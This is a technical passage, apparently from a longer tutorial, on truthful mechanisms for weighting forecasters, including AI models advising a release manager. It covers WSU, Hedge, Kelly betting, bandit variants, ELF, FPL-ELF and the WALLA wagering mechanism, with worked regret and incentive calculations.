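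In the earlier example with three advisors and η = 0.5, advisor 1's expected weight is now 0.36111 if it reports its belief of 50%, and 0.36083 if it reports 55%. Hedge fails this test both because of the division and because its multiplier is a curve rather than a straight line, which makes an advisor's expected weight depend on the spread of its possible losses as well as their average.

The fraction η limits how much weight an advisor can lose in one round. If advisors staked everything, one that was completely wrong when everyone else was right would lose nearly all its weight at once and might need a very long time to earn it back. With η at most 0.5, no advisor can lose more than half its weight in a round, so a weight falls close to zero only after a long run of poor forecasts.

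Advisors A, B and C from the previous section began with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and reported 80%, 60% and 10%. With η = 0.1, their weights move as follows:

| Advisor | Weight before | Weight if the change fails | Weight if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5095 | 0.4895 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3021 | 0.3021 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1884 | 0.2084 |

C gave a 10% chance to something that happened, and it lost less than 6% of its weight.

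### The regret bound, line by line

The proof that WSU is no-regret follows the weight of the advisor that turns out best. That advisor starts with a weight of 1/K, and each round t multiplies its weight by 1 − η × L(t), where L(t) is its relative loss in that round.

1. No weight can exceed 1, so the product of all T multipliers is at most K.
2. Taking logarithms, the sum of ln(1 − η × L(t)) over all rounds is at most ln K.
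3. For any x up to 1/2, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². So −η × (sum of L(t)) − η² × (sum of L(t)²) is also at most ln K.
4. L(t) is the best advisor's loss minus the average loss, so the sum of L(t) with its sign reversed is the regret R. Dividing by η gives R ≤ (ln K)/η + η × (sum of L(t)²).
5. A relative loss is never larger than 1 in size, so R ≤ (ln K)/η + η × T.
6. The two terms are equal when η = √(ln K / T), and the bound becomes R ≤ 2√(T ln K).

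Strictly, this bounds the regret of a principal that follows one advisor, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight. The bound also holds for a principal that takes the weighted average of the forecasts, because the squared error of the average is never more than the expected squared error of the random choice.

With ten advisors and 250 days, the step size in line 6 is about 0.096 and the regret bound is 48, or 0.19 a day. This guarantee is nearly useless to the release manager. If one change in twenty fails, a principal that ignored its advisors and reported 5% every day would lose less than 0.05 a day, so it would satisfy the bound too. Lowering the bound to 0.01 a day takes about 92,000 rounds.

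Line 4 is more useful than line 6, because advisors' losses usually differ by much less than 1. Suppose the best advisor's squared relative loss averages 0.01. With η = 0.5, line 4 then limits the regret over 250 days to 5.9, or 0.023 a day. When the advisors mostly agree, a principal can therefore use a much larger step size than the standard formula gives.

The formula also requires the principal to know T in advance. The usual remedy is to guess a number of rounds and, each time that many have passed, double the number and restart with equal weights. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4. It works badly for untrusted advisors because every restart erases the track record and gives a discredited advisor its full starting weight again. A fixed step size keeps the track record but loses some of the theoretical guarantee.

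When the principal averages the forecasts and uses the squared error, Hedge with a suitable step size has regret of order ln K, which does not grow with the number of rounds. Hedge is not truthful, however, and the known truthful rules have weaker guarantees. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether any truthful rule can match Hedge here.

Sadeghi and Fazel extend the problem to a principal that wants to pick a panel of m advisors, as a tournament does when it honours its top forecasters. The principal could run WSU and treat each possible panel as one advisor, but there are over two million ways to choose 5 advisors from 50. They propose a method that needs less computation, which adds fresh random noise to each advisor's total past loss and picks the m advisors with the lowest results. This method is approximately truthful with some kinds of noise, such as Laplace noise, but not with the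 more familiar Gaussian noise.

### How fast a bad advisor fades

At η = 0.05, an advisor with a steady relative loss of 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its weight each round. To find how long a hundredfold cut takes, divide ln 100 by −ln 0.995, which gives about 920 rounds. The same sum for other cases gives:

| Steady relative loss | Rounds at η = 0.05 | Rounds at η = 0.1 | Rounds at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
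| 0.01 | 9,200 | 4,600 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 920 | 460 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 305 | 150 | 28 |

920 rounds take two and a half years at one change a day, but under ten days at a company that ships a hundred changes a day. The number of outcomes a principal sees probably matters more than its choice of algorithm.

An inaccurate advisor loses weight even more slowly when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of changes fail, and an advisor's rivals report 5% every day and hold nearly all the weight. If the advisor reports 70% every day, it needs about 215 rounds at η = 0.05 to lose 99% of its weight. If it reports 10% every day, twice the true rate, its extra loss averages only 0.0025, and losing 99% of its weight takes about 37,000 rounds. For practical purposes its weight never fades, though it also does little damage on an average day.

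Dominant advisors also lose weight slowly, because the mechanism compares their losses with a weighted average that consists mostly of those same losses. If an advisor holds 90% of the weight and its loss each round exceeds everyone else's by 0.3, its relative loss is only 0.03. At η = 0.05, its share of the weight takes nearly 150 rounds to fall to 50%.

A larger step size speeds this up, but it also makes an advisor lose more weight through bad luck. At η = 0.5, C would have lost 29% of its weight after the one failed change.

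### Bettors who follow Bayes' rule

WSU moves weight cautiously. A market moves it much faster if every trader bets by the *Kelly criterion*. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the result is exactly Bayesian updating. A Kelly bettor chooses its stake to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. If a contract that pays 1 on failure costs m, and the bettor believes that failure has a probability p greater than m, it bets a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on failure. If p is below m, it bets a fraction (m − p)/m against failure.

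Supply and demand balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs, and the principal's combined forecast is calculated the same way. A failure multiplies each bettor's wealth by p/m, and a success multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m), where p is the bettor's probability of failure and m is the price. Bayes' rule uses the same factors, with each bettor's wealth as the probability that it is the one with the right model of the world.

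For A, B and C the price is 0.60. After a failure, the rules compare as follows:

| Advisor | Before | WSU, η = 0.1 | WSU, everything staked | Kelly betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.595 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.188 | 0.084 | 0.033 |

The regret bound for Kelly bettors has a short proof using *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability a forecast assigned to what actually happened. Multiplying the factors over all rounds shows that a bettor's final wealth is its starting wealth times e^(market's total log loss − bettor's total log loss). No bettor's wealth can exceed the market's total wealth of 1, so the market's regret is at most ln(1/starting wealth). With ten bettors who start with equal wealth, the total regret is at most 2.3, however long the market runs and whatever the outcomes.

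Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and randomly drawn beliefs about a repeated event with even odds. The market price closely tracked the event's observed frequency, even though no bettor's beliefs changed. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred 10 times, wealth was distributed across the bettors' beliefs just as probability would be for a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior and seen the same results.

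Many gamblers bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, much as WSU stakes only a fraction of each weight. In the simulation with a fraction of 0.2, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price reflected recent outcomes more than old ones. That could help a principal whose advisors improve or get worse over time.

Using Bayes' rule to set the weights can reward an advisor for lying. The bettors in this model want growth and ignore their own effect on the price, but an advisor might instead want the largest expected weight after the next round. Suppose C is such an advisor and believes that failure has a 10% chance. Under the Bayesian update, it expects a weight of 0.408 if it reports 10% and 0.429 if it reports 0%. If it reports 0% and the failure happens, C permanently loses all its weight, but it accepts that risk because it cares only about the next round.

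The appendix of Luo and colleagues' 2026 paper derives the same update from a wagering mechanism. They have honest advisors stake their whole budgets in the weighted-score mechanism, and score each advisor by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the weighted average of those probabilities. An advisor's net payment equals its weight times the rate at which extra weight for that advisor would have reduced the combined forecast's log loss. The budgets follow a multiplicative-weights update, which is Bayes' rule. Luo and colleagues point out that the constant regret bound is better than WSU's but requires giving up truthfulness.

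The stated bound compares the combined forecast with any fixed mixture of advisors, but the proof supports only a comparison with a single advisor. Suppose two advisors alternate between giving 90% and 10% to whatever happens, with one giving 90% whenever the other gives 10%. An equal mixture gives 50% every time and loses 0.69 a round. The Bayesian weights shift toward whichever advisor was right last, so the combined forecast alternates between 50% and 18%. Its loss averages 1.20 a round, and the total gap grows without limit. A principal whose advisors are good at different times would do better with weights that move slowly.

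Yiling Chen and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan showed in 2010 that a large class of automated market makers works like no-regret learning algorithms. In the best-known design, the price of each outcome is proportional to e^(contracts sold / b), where b is a constant that sets how slowly prices move. Hedge uses the same formula, with the negative of each advisor's total loss in place of the contracts sold. The market maker's maximum loss to traders corresponds to regret. But the possible outcomes correspond to the advisors, so the result doesn't directly show which traders deserve trust. Roughgarden and Schrijvers saw no comparable link for advisors that want influence. Freeman and colleagues later found one by using wagers instead of market prices.

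### When the principal sees only one advisor

So far the principal has seen every forecast in every round. That is realistic when ten models each need a few seconds to answer, but less so when each forecast requires an expensive investigation. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that pays one forecaster $1,000 to research an event and hears nothing from the others. Computer scientists call this the *bandit* setting, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler learns only about the machine they play.

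Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to this setting under the name WSU-UX, where UX stands for uniform exploration. The principal usually picks one advisor at random in proportion to weight, but with a small probability γ it gives all advisors an equal chance. It then divides the chosen advisor's loss by the probability of having chosen it, and records a loss of zero for everyone else. For example, if the chosen advisor had a 5% chance of selection and lost 0.4, its estimated loss is 8. Averaged over the random choice, each advisor's estimate equals its true loss, so the principal can use the estimates in the WSU formula. An advisor's expected weight still falls linearly with its own loss, so advisors still have an incentive to report honestly.

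Exploration prevents an estimate from becoming so large that a weight turns negative. It also reduces accuracy, because the principal sometimes consults an advisor it knows to be poor. Freeman and colleagues proved that regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3). For ten advisors, this bound guarantees nothing until about 2,950 rounds, because regret can never exceed 1 per round. EXP3, the standard method for honest advisors, has regret of order √(TK ln K), which grows more slowly with T.

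For four years nobody knew whether the gap came from the proof, from WSU-UX or from truthfulness itself. Mortazavi and colleagues ruled out the first explanation. They considered two advisors. The first is wrong in every round for the first 1% of the time and right in every round after that, and the second does the reverse. The first advisor is much better overall, but it has almost no weight by the time it becomes reliable. The principal rarely picks it, and picking it in an early round produces a very large loss estimate. A small step size makes the recovery slow, a small γ makes the estimates noisy, and a large γ wastes rounds on random picks. However the principal sets the step size and γ, regret on some sequence of losses grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

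*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) then showed that requiring truthfulness does not cause the extra regret either. WSU-UX uses a linear approximation to a Hedge-style update, and the approximation is poor for rarely chosen advisors with huge estimated losses. Zimmert and Marinov first multiply the chosen advisor's loss by 1 − η/(its probability of selection), which reduces the loss most for advisors that the principal seldom picks. The advisor cannot influence this factor, so reporting honestly is still its best strategy. This change alone lowers regret to order √(KT ln K), the same as EXP3.

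They also propose LB-Prod, an algorithm that needs no division by small probabilities and has regret of order √(KT ln T). The principal removes a fraction of the chosen advisor's weight equal to η times its loss, then shares the removed weight among all the advisors, including the chosen one, in proportion to the squares of their weights. Suppose the principal picks C on the night of the failure, with η = 0.1. C's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.186, while A's rises to 0.511 and B's to 0.304, although the principal never saw A's or B's forecasts. A third algorithm, TS-Prod, lowers the regret to order √(KT). If each advisor's losses come from a fixed distribution and one advisor is clearly best, TS-Prod's regret grows only with ln T.

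When advisors are myopic, a principal that can get only one forecast per round can now give them an incentive to report honestly without worsening its rate of regret. Zimmert and Marinov leave open what happens when advisors look further ahead than the next round.

### A test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on forecasts of American football games from a public contest run by FiveThirtyEight. They used two seasons of 267 games each. More than 15,000 people took part in each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast every game. Freeman and colleagues drew ten random groups of each size from the people who had forecast every game, ran every algorithm 50 times on each group, and compared the algorithm's total squared error with that of the group's best forecaster.

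WSU performed almost identically to multiplicative weights, both when the principal followed one forecaster at random and when it averaged the forecasts. Hedge did better than WSU and multiplicative weights, as the theory for the squared error predicts. When the principal saw only the chosen forecaster, WSU-UX did slightly worse than EXP3 but far better than its T^(2/3) bound suggests. ELF-X, a lottery-based method for advisors that plan ahead, did worse than WSU, especially in large groups.

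All the algorithms received the same forecasts, and the forecasters had never heard of the algorithms. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a truthful rule loses when nobody is trying to game it, but not how much a principal gains from honest reports. The truthful rule lost very little accuracy compared with multiplicative weights and somewhat more compared with Hedge. The forecasters were also unusually committed and competed on a leaderboard, and football games are much closer to even odds than software failures are.

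In a longer simulation with 50 artificial forecasters and 2,500 rounds, Freeman and colleagues raised the probability of the event from 40% to 60% halfway through. One group of forecasters leaned low, one leaned high, and a third spread its forecasts evenly. WSU again matched multiplicative weights. When the principal averaged the forecasts, every algorithm had negative regret, meaning that the combined forecast beat the best individual, because the forecasters' errors were independent and cancelled out. A principal that consults ten similar language models should not count on their errors doing the same.

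## Advisors who plan several rounds ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), honesty is the best choice for an advisor that is only trying to maximize its weight in the next round. A vendor on a one-year contract cares about the whole year, and might give up a little weight now by misreporting in order to gain more later. Freeman and colleagues found a case with two advisors and two rounds in which an advisor gains by doing this.

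Both advisors start with a weight of 0.5. In the first round, advisor 1 believes that failure is 70% likely and advisor 2 reports 40%. In the second, advisor 1 believes 60% and advisor 2 reports 0%. Advisor 1 tries to maximize its expected weight after the second round. With a step size η of 0.5, that weight is 0.5560146 if it reports honestly in both rounds and 0.5560159 if it reports 69.9% in the first. Its best first-round report is about 69.4%, which gains it four millionths of the total weight compared with honest reporting.

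With two advisors, the weight that WSU moves in a round is proportional to the product of their weights, which is largest when the weights are equal. Advisor 1 expects to beat its rival easily in the second round, so it will gain more there if the weights are still close to equal. Moving its first-round report slightly closer to its rival's makes its weight swing less in that round. It loses a little expected weight in the first round but gains slightly more in expectation in the second.

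The gain shrinks quickly as the step size η gets smaller. At η = 0.1, the best lie gains about a billionth of the total weight. An advisor gains by reporting 69.9% only if η is above about 0.15 (the paper gives 0.07 because of an arithmetic error). Freeman and colleagues leave open whether WSU rewards larger lies in other cases.

### One prize at the end

The incentive to lie is far stronger if the principal awards a single prize based on the whole record. Suppose the release manager tries out ten models for a year and then signs a contract with the one with the lowest total loss. Second place is worth nothing, so each vendor cares about its expected loss only as far as it affects its chance of coming first.

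*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice has the best forecast but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not. She can raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0% or 100%.

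Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* reports that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Exaggeration does not always hurt the principal. The same paper cites a model in which forecasters have some shared and some private information, and a simple average of their forecasts is more accurate when they exaggerate than when they are honest. But a principal with honest forecasts can make the average more extreme itself, and methods that do so usually beat simple averaging. Contestants who study their rivals also have less time to work on the question.

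To make honesty strictly better than every lie, the principal has to use chance in picking the winner. A deterministic rule has only finitely many possible results, but an advisor has infinitely many possible reports, so some lies must lead to the same result as the truth.

### A lottery for every event

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proposes a lottery called ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. After each event, the principal draws one advisor as that event's winner. With K advisors, each wins with probability

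(1/K) × (1 − its own loss + the average loss of the others).

These probabilities add up to one. Advisors A, B and C from the earlier example reported 80%, 60% and 10%. If the change fails, they win the lottery with probabilities of 48%, 42% and 10%. If the change works, their probabilities are 18%, 32% and 50%.

In plain ELF, the principal picks one event at random and gives the final prize to the advisor that won that event's lottery. In I-ELF (the I stands for independent events), the principal gives the prize to the advisor that won the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that I-ELF picks the most accurate advisor approaches one. With K advisors, plain ELF gives each advisor at most a 2/K chance of winning, so a perfect forecaster among ten would win at most 20% of the time.

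I-ELF encourages honesty because each lottery's odds are linear in the loss. Consider one advisor on one day, and hold the results of all the other lotteries fixed. Let V be its chance of taking the final prize if it wins today's lottery, and U its average chance if a rival wins instead. Raising its loss by some amount lowers its chance of winning today by that amount divided by K, and spreads the difference equally over its rivals. Its overall chance of the prize is therefore

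a part it cannot influence − (V − U) × its own loss / K.

Winning a lottery never makes the advisor worse off, so V is at least as large as U. The advisor therefore does best by minimising its expected loss, which means reporting its belief if the loss is proper. But in an ordinary contest, an advisor's chance of winning jumps when its total loss falls below a rival's, so it gains by betting on the outcomes that would put it ahead.

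I-ELF can also rank advisors. Vendors care about their place on a public leaderboard, so sorting it by total score recreates the contest incentive even if the principal sets weights by a truthful rule. Sorting by the number of I-ELF lotteries each advisor has won keeps honesty optimal for any advisor that prefers a higher place to a lower one.

### From contests to daily weights

The principal can set daily weights with any contest rule by rerunning the contest each morning on all past days and following the winner. An advisor's weight is then its chance of winning the rerun. I-ELF does badly when used this way. Suppose two advisors always report 0% or 100% and always disagree. The one that is right is certain to win the day's lottery, so the principal follows whichever advisor has been right more often. If each advisor is wrong whenever it is in the lead, the principal loses an average of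 0.75 a day and each advisor loses 0.5, so the regret never shrinks below 0.25 a day.

Freeman and colleagues fixed this in 2020 with ELF-X. It compares each advisor's loss with the average loss of all advisors, including that advisor, so the advisor that is right has only a 75% chance of winning. They proved that ELF-X is truthful for advisors that plan ahead but could not prove that it is no-regret.

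In Freeman and colleagues' tests on football forecasts, ELF-X's regret seemed to level off with five forecasters, though it stayed above WSU's. ELF-X did better in the simulation where the probability of the event changed halfway through. It had been slow to shift weight to the group that was best in the first half, so it had less weight to shift back, and it briefly beat WSU and Hedge after the change. When the principal averaged the forecasts, ELF-X did best. Freeman and colleagues still recommended WSU in practice, even for advisors that plan ahead, because the lies WSU rewards are so small.

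### FPL-ELF

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first method that is both exactly truthful for advisors that plan ahead and provably no-regret. They call it FPL-ELF. Each morning, the principal does the following:

1. For every past day, it draws one advisor as that day's candidate, giving all K advisors the same chance.
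2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, using the candidate's loss on that day.
3. It adds up each advisor's penalty points and includes a tiny random amount to break ties.
4. It follows the advisor with the lowest total.

The next morning, it throws away all the draws and starts again. If it kept them, an advisor might work out that it was too far behind for today's report to matter, and would then have no reason to be honest.

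FPL stands for *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, a family of no-regret methods that add random noise to each advisor's total loss and follow the advisor with the lowest result. Penalty points fit this pattern. Each day, an advisor receives a point with probability (1/K) × (1/2 + loss/4). Multiplying the day's points by 4K and subtracting 2 gives a number that equals the advisor's loss on average. Ranking advisors by penalty points therefore ranks them by total loss plus noise.

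A penalty works better than a reward here because it keeps the leader stable. The leader can lose its place only on a day when it is the candidate, which happens with probability 1/K. If the principal gave rewards instead, any close rival could overtake the leader on days when the leader was not the candidate. The proof of the regret bound depends on the leader changing rarely. It analyses a version of FPL-ELF that keeps its old draws and has the same expected regret.

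However, the loss estimates are very noisy. With ten advisors, each daily estimate of a loss between 0 and 1 is either −2 or 38. Suppose one advisor's loss exceeds everyone else's by 0.3 every day for 250 days. On average, it receives about 14 penalty points and each rival about 12.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. After the 250 days, FPL-ELF still follows the bad advisor about 4% of the time, down from 10% at the start. Under WSU with η = 0.1, that advisor's weight would have fallen to about 0.005%.

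The regret bounds differ in the same way. FPL-ELF's regret after T rounds is of order √(TK) × log T, while WSU's grows with K only as √(ln K).

| | WSU | FPL-ELF |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of regret with 10 advisors | 1.5√T | 3.2√T × log T |
| Growth of regret with 1,000 advisors | 2.6√T | 32√T × log T |
| Rounds before the bound guarantees anything, 10 advisors | 10 | about 6,000 |
| Rounds before the bound guarantees anything, 1,000 advisors | 28 | nearly 2 million |

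The first two rows leave out constant factors, while the last two include them. The figures for FPL-ELF count only one term of the bound, so the true figures are higher. With ten advisors and one change a day, FPL-ELF would need more than 16 years before its guarantee became informative.

Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly truthful method for such advisors has regret of at least order √(TK), but they have not proved it. The extra regret arises because FPL-ELF uses only one advisor's loss from each day. Giving every advisor its own independent penalty draw each day would remove most of this extra regret, but Komiyama and colleagues proved that the change breaks truthfulness even with two advisors and two rounds. The same outcome would then affect both advisors' draws, so an advisor would care more about the outcome that kept the two advisors close.

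FPL-ELF also has a version for a principal that sees only the forecast it pays for. This version consults an advisor at random and records its loss on a random fraction of days equal to the cube root of K/T, which is about one day in three with ten advisors and 250 days. On all other days, it follows the advisor with the fewest penalty points. Regret is of order T^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × log T. If the principal can also buy a second forecast each day from a random advisor, regret returns to order √(TK) × log T.

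### When one day's result says something about the next

I-ELF, ELF-X and FPL-ELF are truthful only under *belief independence*, which means that learning one day's forecasts and outcome would not change what an advisor expects on any other day. An advisor may still think its rivals know more than it does about today's change, so FPL-ELF allows for advisors that treat one another's forecasts as evidence. The assumption of immutable beliefs rules this out.

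Komiyama and colleagues explain how honesty fails without belief independence. Suppose an advisor has one rival and thinks the rival's loss today will show whether the rival will be good or bad for the rest of the year. If the rival turns out to be good, the advisor has little chance of being chosen whatever it reports, so today's report matters mainly if the rival turns out to be bad. A rival that has reported a 90% chance of failure will look bad only if the change works. An advisor that believes failure is 60% likely therefore does better by reporting a much lower figure, which helps it if the change works. In the earlier formula, V − U is in this case larger when the change works than when it fails.

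AI advisors would often break the assumption. An advisor that is unsure how good a rival is will learn from the rival's first results, and such uncertainty is likely when the rival is a new model. The events may also be linked, since a fault that makes Monday's change fail may still be in the code on Tuesday. Two rivals built on the same base model may make the same mistakes, so a miss by one predicts a miss by the other. Komiyama and colleagues do not estimate how large the resulting lies would be.

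Plain ELF stays truthful without the assumption. A single randomly chosen event decides the prize, so an advisor cannot gain by linking one day's report to another day's result. However, plain ELF limits any advisor's chance of winning to 2/K, which makes it almost useless for setting weights.

### Settling for nearly honest reports

Frongillo and colleagues instead keep an ordinary learning algorithm and limit how far an advisor would want to stray from its belief when reporting. They call a method *γ-approximately truthful* if any report further than γ from the advisor's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives a better expected result whatever the rivals do. A weaker definition would require only that an advisor gain little by lying. A principal could satisfy it by mixing in a large share of equal weights, but advisors might then still report anything, and the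 principal needs the reports themselves to be accurate.

The result covers *Follow the Regularised Leader*, a family of methods that choose weights to maximise total past score minus a penalty for concentrating on a few advisors. Hedge, the best-known member, with step size η below 1/4, is 4η-approximately truthful for any advisor that cares about its weight in some mixture of future rounds.

An advisor's best lie depends on how sensitive its future weight is to its own loss. Call this sensitivity g₁ if the change fails and g₀ if it works. The advisor's best report satisfies

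odds of failure in its report = odds in its belief × g₁/g₀.

If the two sensitivities are equal, an advisor does best by reporting honestly. One outcome changes each advisor's total loss by at most 1, which under Hedge keeps g₁/g₀ between e^(−3η) and e^(3η). An advisor therefore has little reason to lie when the step size η is small. Some other members of the family lack this bound. Under a squared penalty, for example, an advisor that is far behind can have zero sensitivity after one outcome but not the other.

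Hedge's regret, measured against the advisors' true beliefs, is at most 2√(10T ln K) when η = √(ln K / 10T). This bound is about three times WSU's and grows just as slowly with the number of advisors. For ten advisors and 250 days, η is about 0.03. The general theorem then limits lies to 12 percentage points, and the formula for the odds lowers the limit to 2.3 points. Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

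Hedge can also award a single final prize by drawing the winner with probabilities equal to its final weights. Suppose the principal wants a 95% chance of picking an advisor whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. With ten advisors, Frongillo and colleagues' bounds show that 30,000 events are enough for I-ELF and 120,000 for Hedge. With 1,000 advisors, the figures are 5.6 million for I-ELF and 210,000 for Hedge. If the advisors were certain to be honest, picking the one with the best score would require at most about 2,000 events, even with 1,000 advisors.

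This approach assumes less about advisors' reports but more about their beliefs. Frongillo and colleagues assume that beliefs do not change and that advisors consider the events independent. They also assume that each advisor plans against a fixed list of rival reports, so the proof does not cover advisors who react to rivals' earlier reports. Because some lies still bring a small gain, advisors may waste effort looking for them. A smaller η reduces that gain, but the principal then learns more slowly.

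### Choosing several advisors at once

Sadeghi and Fazel's noisy-total method, which selects a panel of m advisors, is another form of Follow the Perturbed Leader. With suitable noise, it is approximately truthful even for advisors that plan ahead. An advisor's best report again depends on a ratio, this time between the probabilities of the noise values that would just get it onto the panel after each outcome. Under Laplace noise, the probability falls by a constant factor with each step away from zero, so the ratio stays close to one however far behind the advisor is. Under Gaussian noise, the probability falls by a growing factor with each step, so an advisor far behind cares almost only about the outcome that would leave it closer to the panel and shifts its report toward that outcome.

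With Laplace noise, regret is of order √(T ln(K/m)), but the limit on how much advisors lie is loose over short periods. When choosing 5 advisors from 50, the limit is 24 percentage points over 250 rounds and 3 points over 10,000.

Sadeghi and Fazel's second method runs a separate copy of WSU for each seat on the panel. If the panel's value is the average performance of its members, each seat's weights are truthful for the next round, and regret is higher by a factor of about √m. A small incentive to lie remains because a seat that draws an advisor already on the panel must draw again. Redrawing has the same effect as dividing by the remaining weight, and a similar step made multiplicative weights untruthful.

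They also apply this method to panels that need only one good member, where the panel's loss is the product of its members' losses. They state that the method remains truthful, but this seems wrong. Suppose the first of two seats goes to an advisor that reports a 0% chance that the change will fail. If the change works, the panel's loss is zero whatever the second member reports. If it fails, the second member gets all the credit for reducing the loss. An advisor competing for the second seat therefore does best in this case by reporting a 100% chance of failure, whatever it believes.

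Sadeghi and Fazel tested both methods on 284 football games from the 2022–23 season, choosing 5 forecasters from groups of 20 and 100. To imitate lying, they added random errors to the forecasts given to the noisy-total method. The errors were as large as their theorem allows, which by their formula is up to about 16 points in the smaller groups and 26 in the larger. The two methods still had similar regret. Strategic lies, though, might all push forecasts in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out across a panel as random errors do.

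### Which method to use

FPL-ELF is the wrong choice for the release manager. It would leave the ten advisors with nearly equal weights for years, and the lies it would remove gain a few millionths of the weight in the only known example. It suits a principal with few advisors and very many outcomes, such as one that scores thousands of forecasts a day, and only if the advisors' beliefs about different events are close to independent.

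The choice is then between WSU and Hedge with a small step size. WSU is exactly truthful for myopic advisors and drops bad advisors quickly, but nobody has proved a limit on how much an advisor who plans ahead might lie, as has been done for Hedge. With the step size of 0.03, Hedge would cut the bad advisor's weight in the earlier example from 10% to about 1% in 250 days, which is slower than WSU but much faster than FPL-ELF. Hedge is the safer choice if the vendors are likely to plan around a year-long contract, while WSU is better if each model is judged afresh every day and has no stake in later rounds.

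Whichever rule sets the daily weights, the manager should not promise a contract to the model with the lowest total loss at the end of the year, because that would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Choosing the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to Hedge's final weights, keeps the incentive small, but the best model may lose the draw.

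## Letting each advisor choose its stake on each question

A running weight averages an advisor's skill over every kind of question, which can hide large differences between them. In tests by Luo and colleagues on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Aloe, a model with extra medical training, got 79.8% right and Google's Gemma 2 got 62.9%. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, Gemma 2 led 87.2% to 80.2%. A principal that asks both kinds of question would give each model a middling weight and use it for both.

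The principal can let each advisor choose its own stake on each question and use the stakes as weights. An advisor can then stake more when it has relevant information that the others lack. For example, one of the release manager's models may have read the log of a failed test that the others have not seen. The principal could instead keep a separate track record for each subject, but those records would not reflect what an advisor has just learned. Someone would also have to choose the subjects in advance, and with ten subjects, each record would grow about a tenth as fast as a single combined record.

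### Why the weighted-score mechanism gives poor stakes

Suppose an advisor stakes w in the weighted-score mechanism, the others stake b in total, and the advisor expects its loss to be smaller than their average loss by D. From the proof in Lambert and colleagues' 2008 paper, its expected profit is

D × w × b / (w + b).

This grows with w, whatever b is. The advisor should stake as much as the rules allow if D is positive and nothing if D is negative. An advisor that expects to be slightly better than the rest stakes the same as one that expects to be far better, so the principal can learn from the stake only whether D is positive.

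Lambert and colleagues did not consider this a defect. They wanted larger bets, and in their model people set their wagers before deciding on a forecast. The Weighted-Score Update avoids the problem by making every advisor stake the same fraction of its weight, but then the stake gives no information about the question.

### A charge that grows with the stake

Luo and colleagues' mechanism is called WALLA, for "advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation". It pays each advisor

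w × (score − baseline − c × w).

The score is a proper score of the advisor's forecast. With Luo and colleagues' settings, it equals 1 minus the squared error for a yes-or-no event. The baseline depends only on the other advisors' forecasts and stakes, and c is a positive constant, set to 1/2 in the experiments.

An advisor's report affects only its own score, which the formula multiplies by the stake the advisor chose. For any positive stake, the advisor therefore maximises its expected score by reporting its belief, and can do no better. This holds whatever the others report or stake. It also holds if the advisor changes its mind after learning their forecasts, so the proof does not require immutable beliefs.

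Now let A be the advantage the advisor expects, meaning its expected score minus the expected baseline. Its expected payoff is wA − cw². The slope of this curve is A − 2cw, which is zero when

w = A / (2c).

If the expected advantage A is negative, the curve falls from the start and the best stake is zero. Otherwise, with c at 1/2, the best stake equals A.

Suppose one of the release manager's advisors is good at judging changes to databases. On these it expects a loss of 0.04, against an average of 0.10 for the others, so its expected advantage is 0.06. If the others stake 0.2 in total, the two mechanisms compare as follows:

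| Stake | Expected profit, weighted-score mechanism | Expected payoff, WALLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| 0.06 | 0.0028 | 0.0018 |
| 0.12 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | −0.44 |

On changes to page layout, the same advisor expects a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the others. It therefore stakes nothing, and the combined forecast uses only the others' forecasts.

If an advisor's stake is off by d from the best amount, its expected payoff falls by c × d², so small errors make little difference. On average, an advisor breaks even if it stakes twice the best amount and loses if it stakes more than that.

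### Two baselines

The baseline in WALLA I is the average of the other advisors' scores, weighted by their stakes. WALLA II instead scores the weighted average of their forecasts. Suppose B and C stake the same amount and give a 60% and a 10% chance that a change will fail, and it does. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.81, so the baseline loss in WALLA I is 0.485. Their average forecast is 35%, so the baseline loss in WALLA II is 0.4225. Because squared error is convex, the WALLA II baseline is always at least as hard to beat as the WALLA I baseline.

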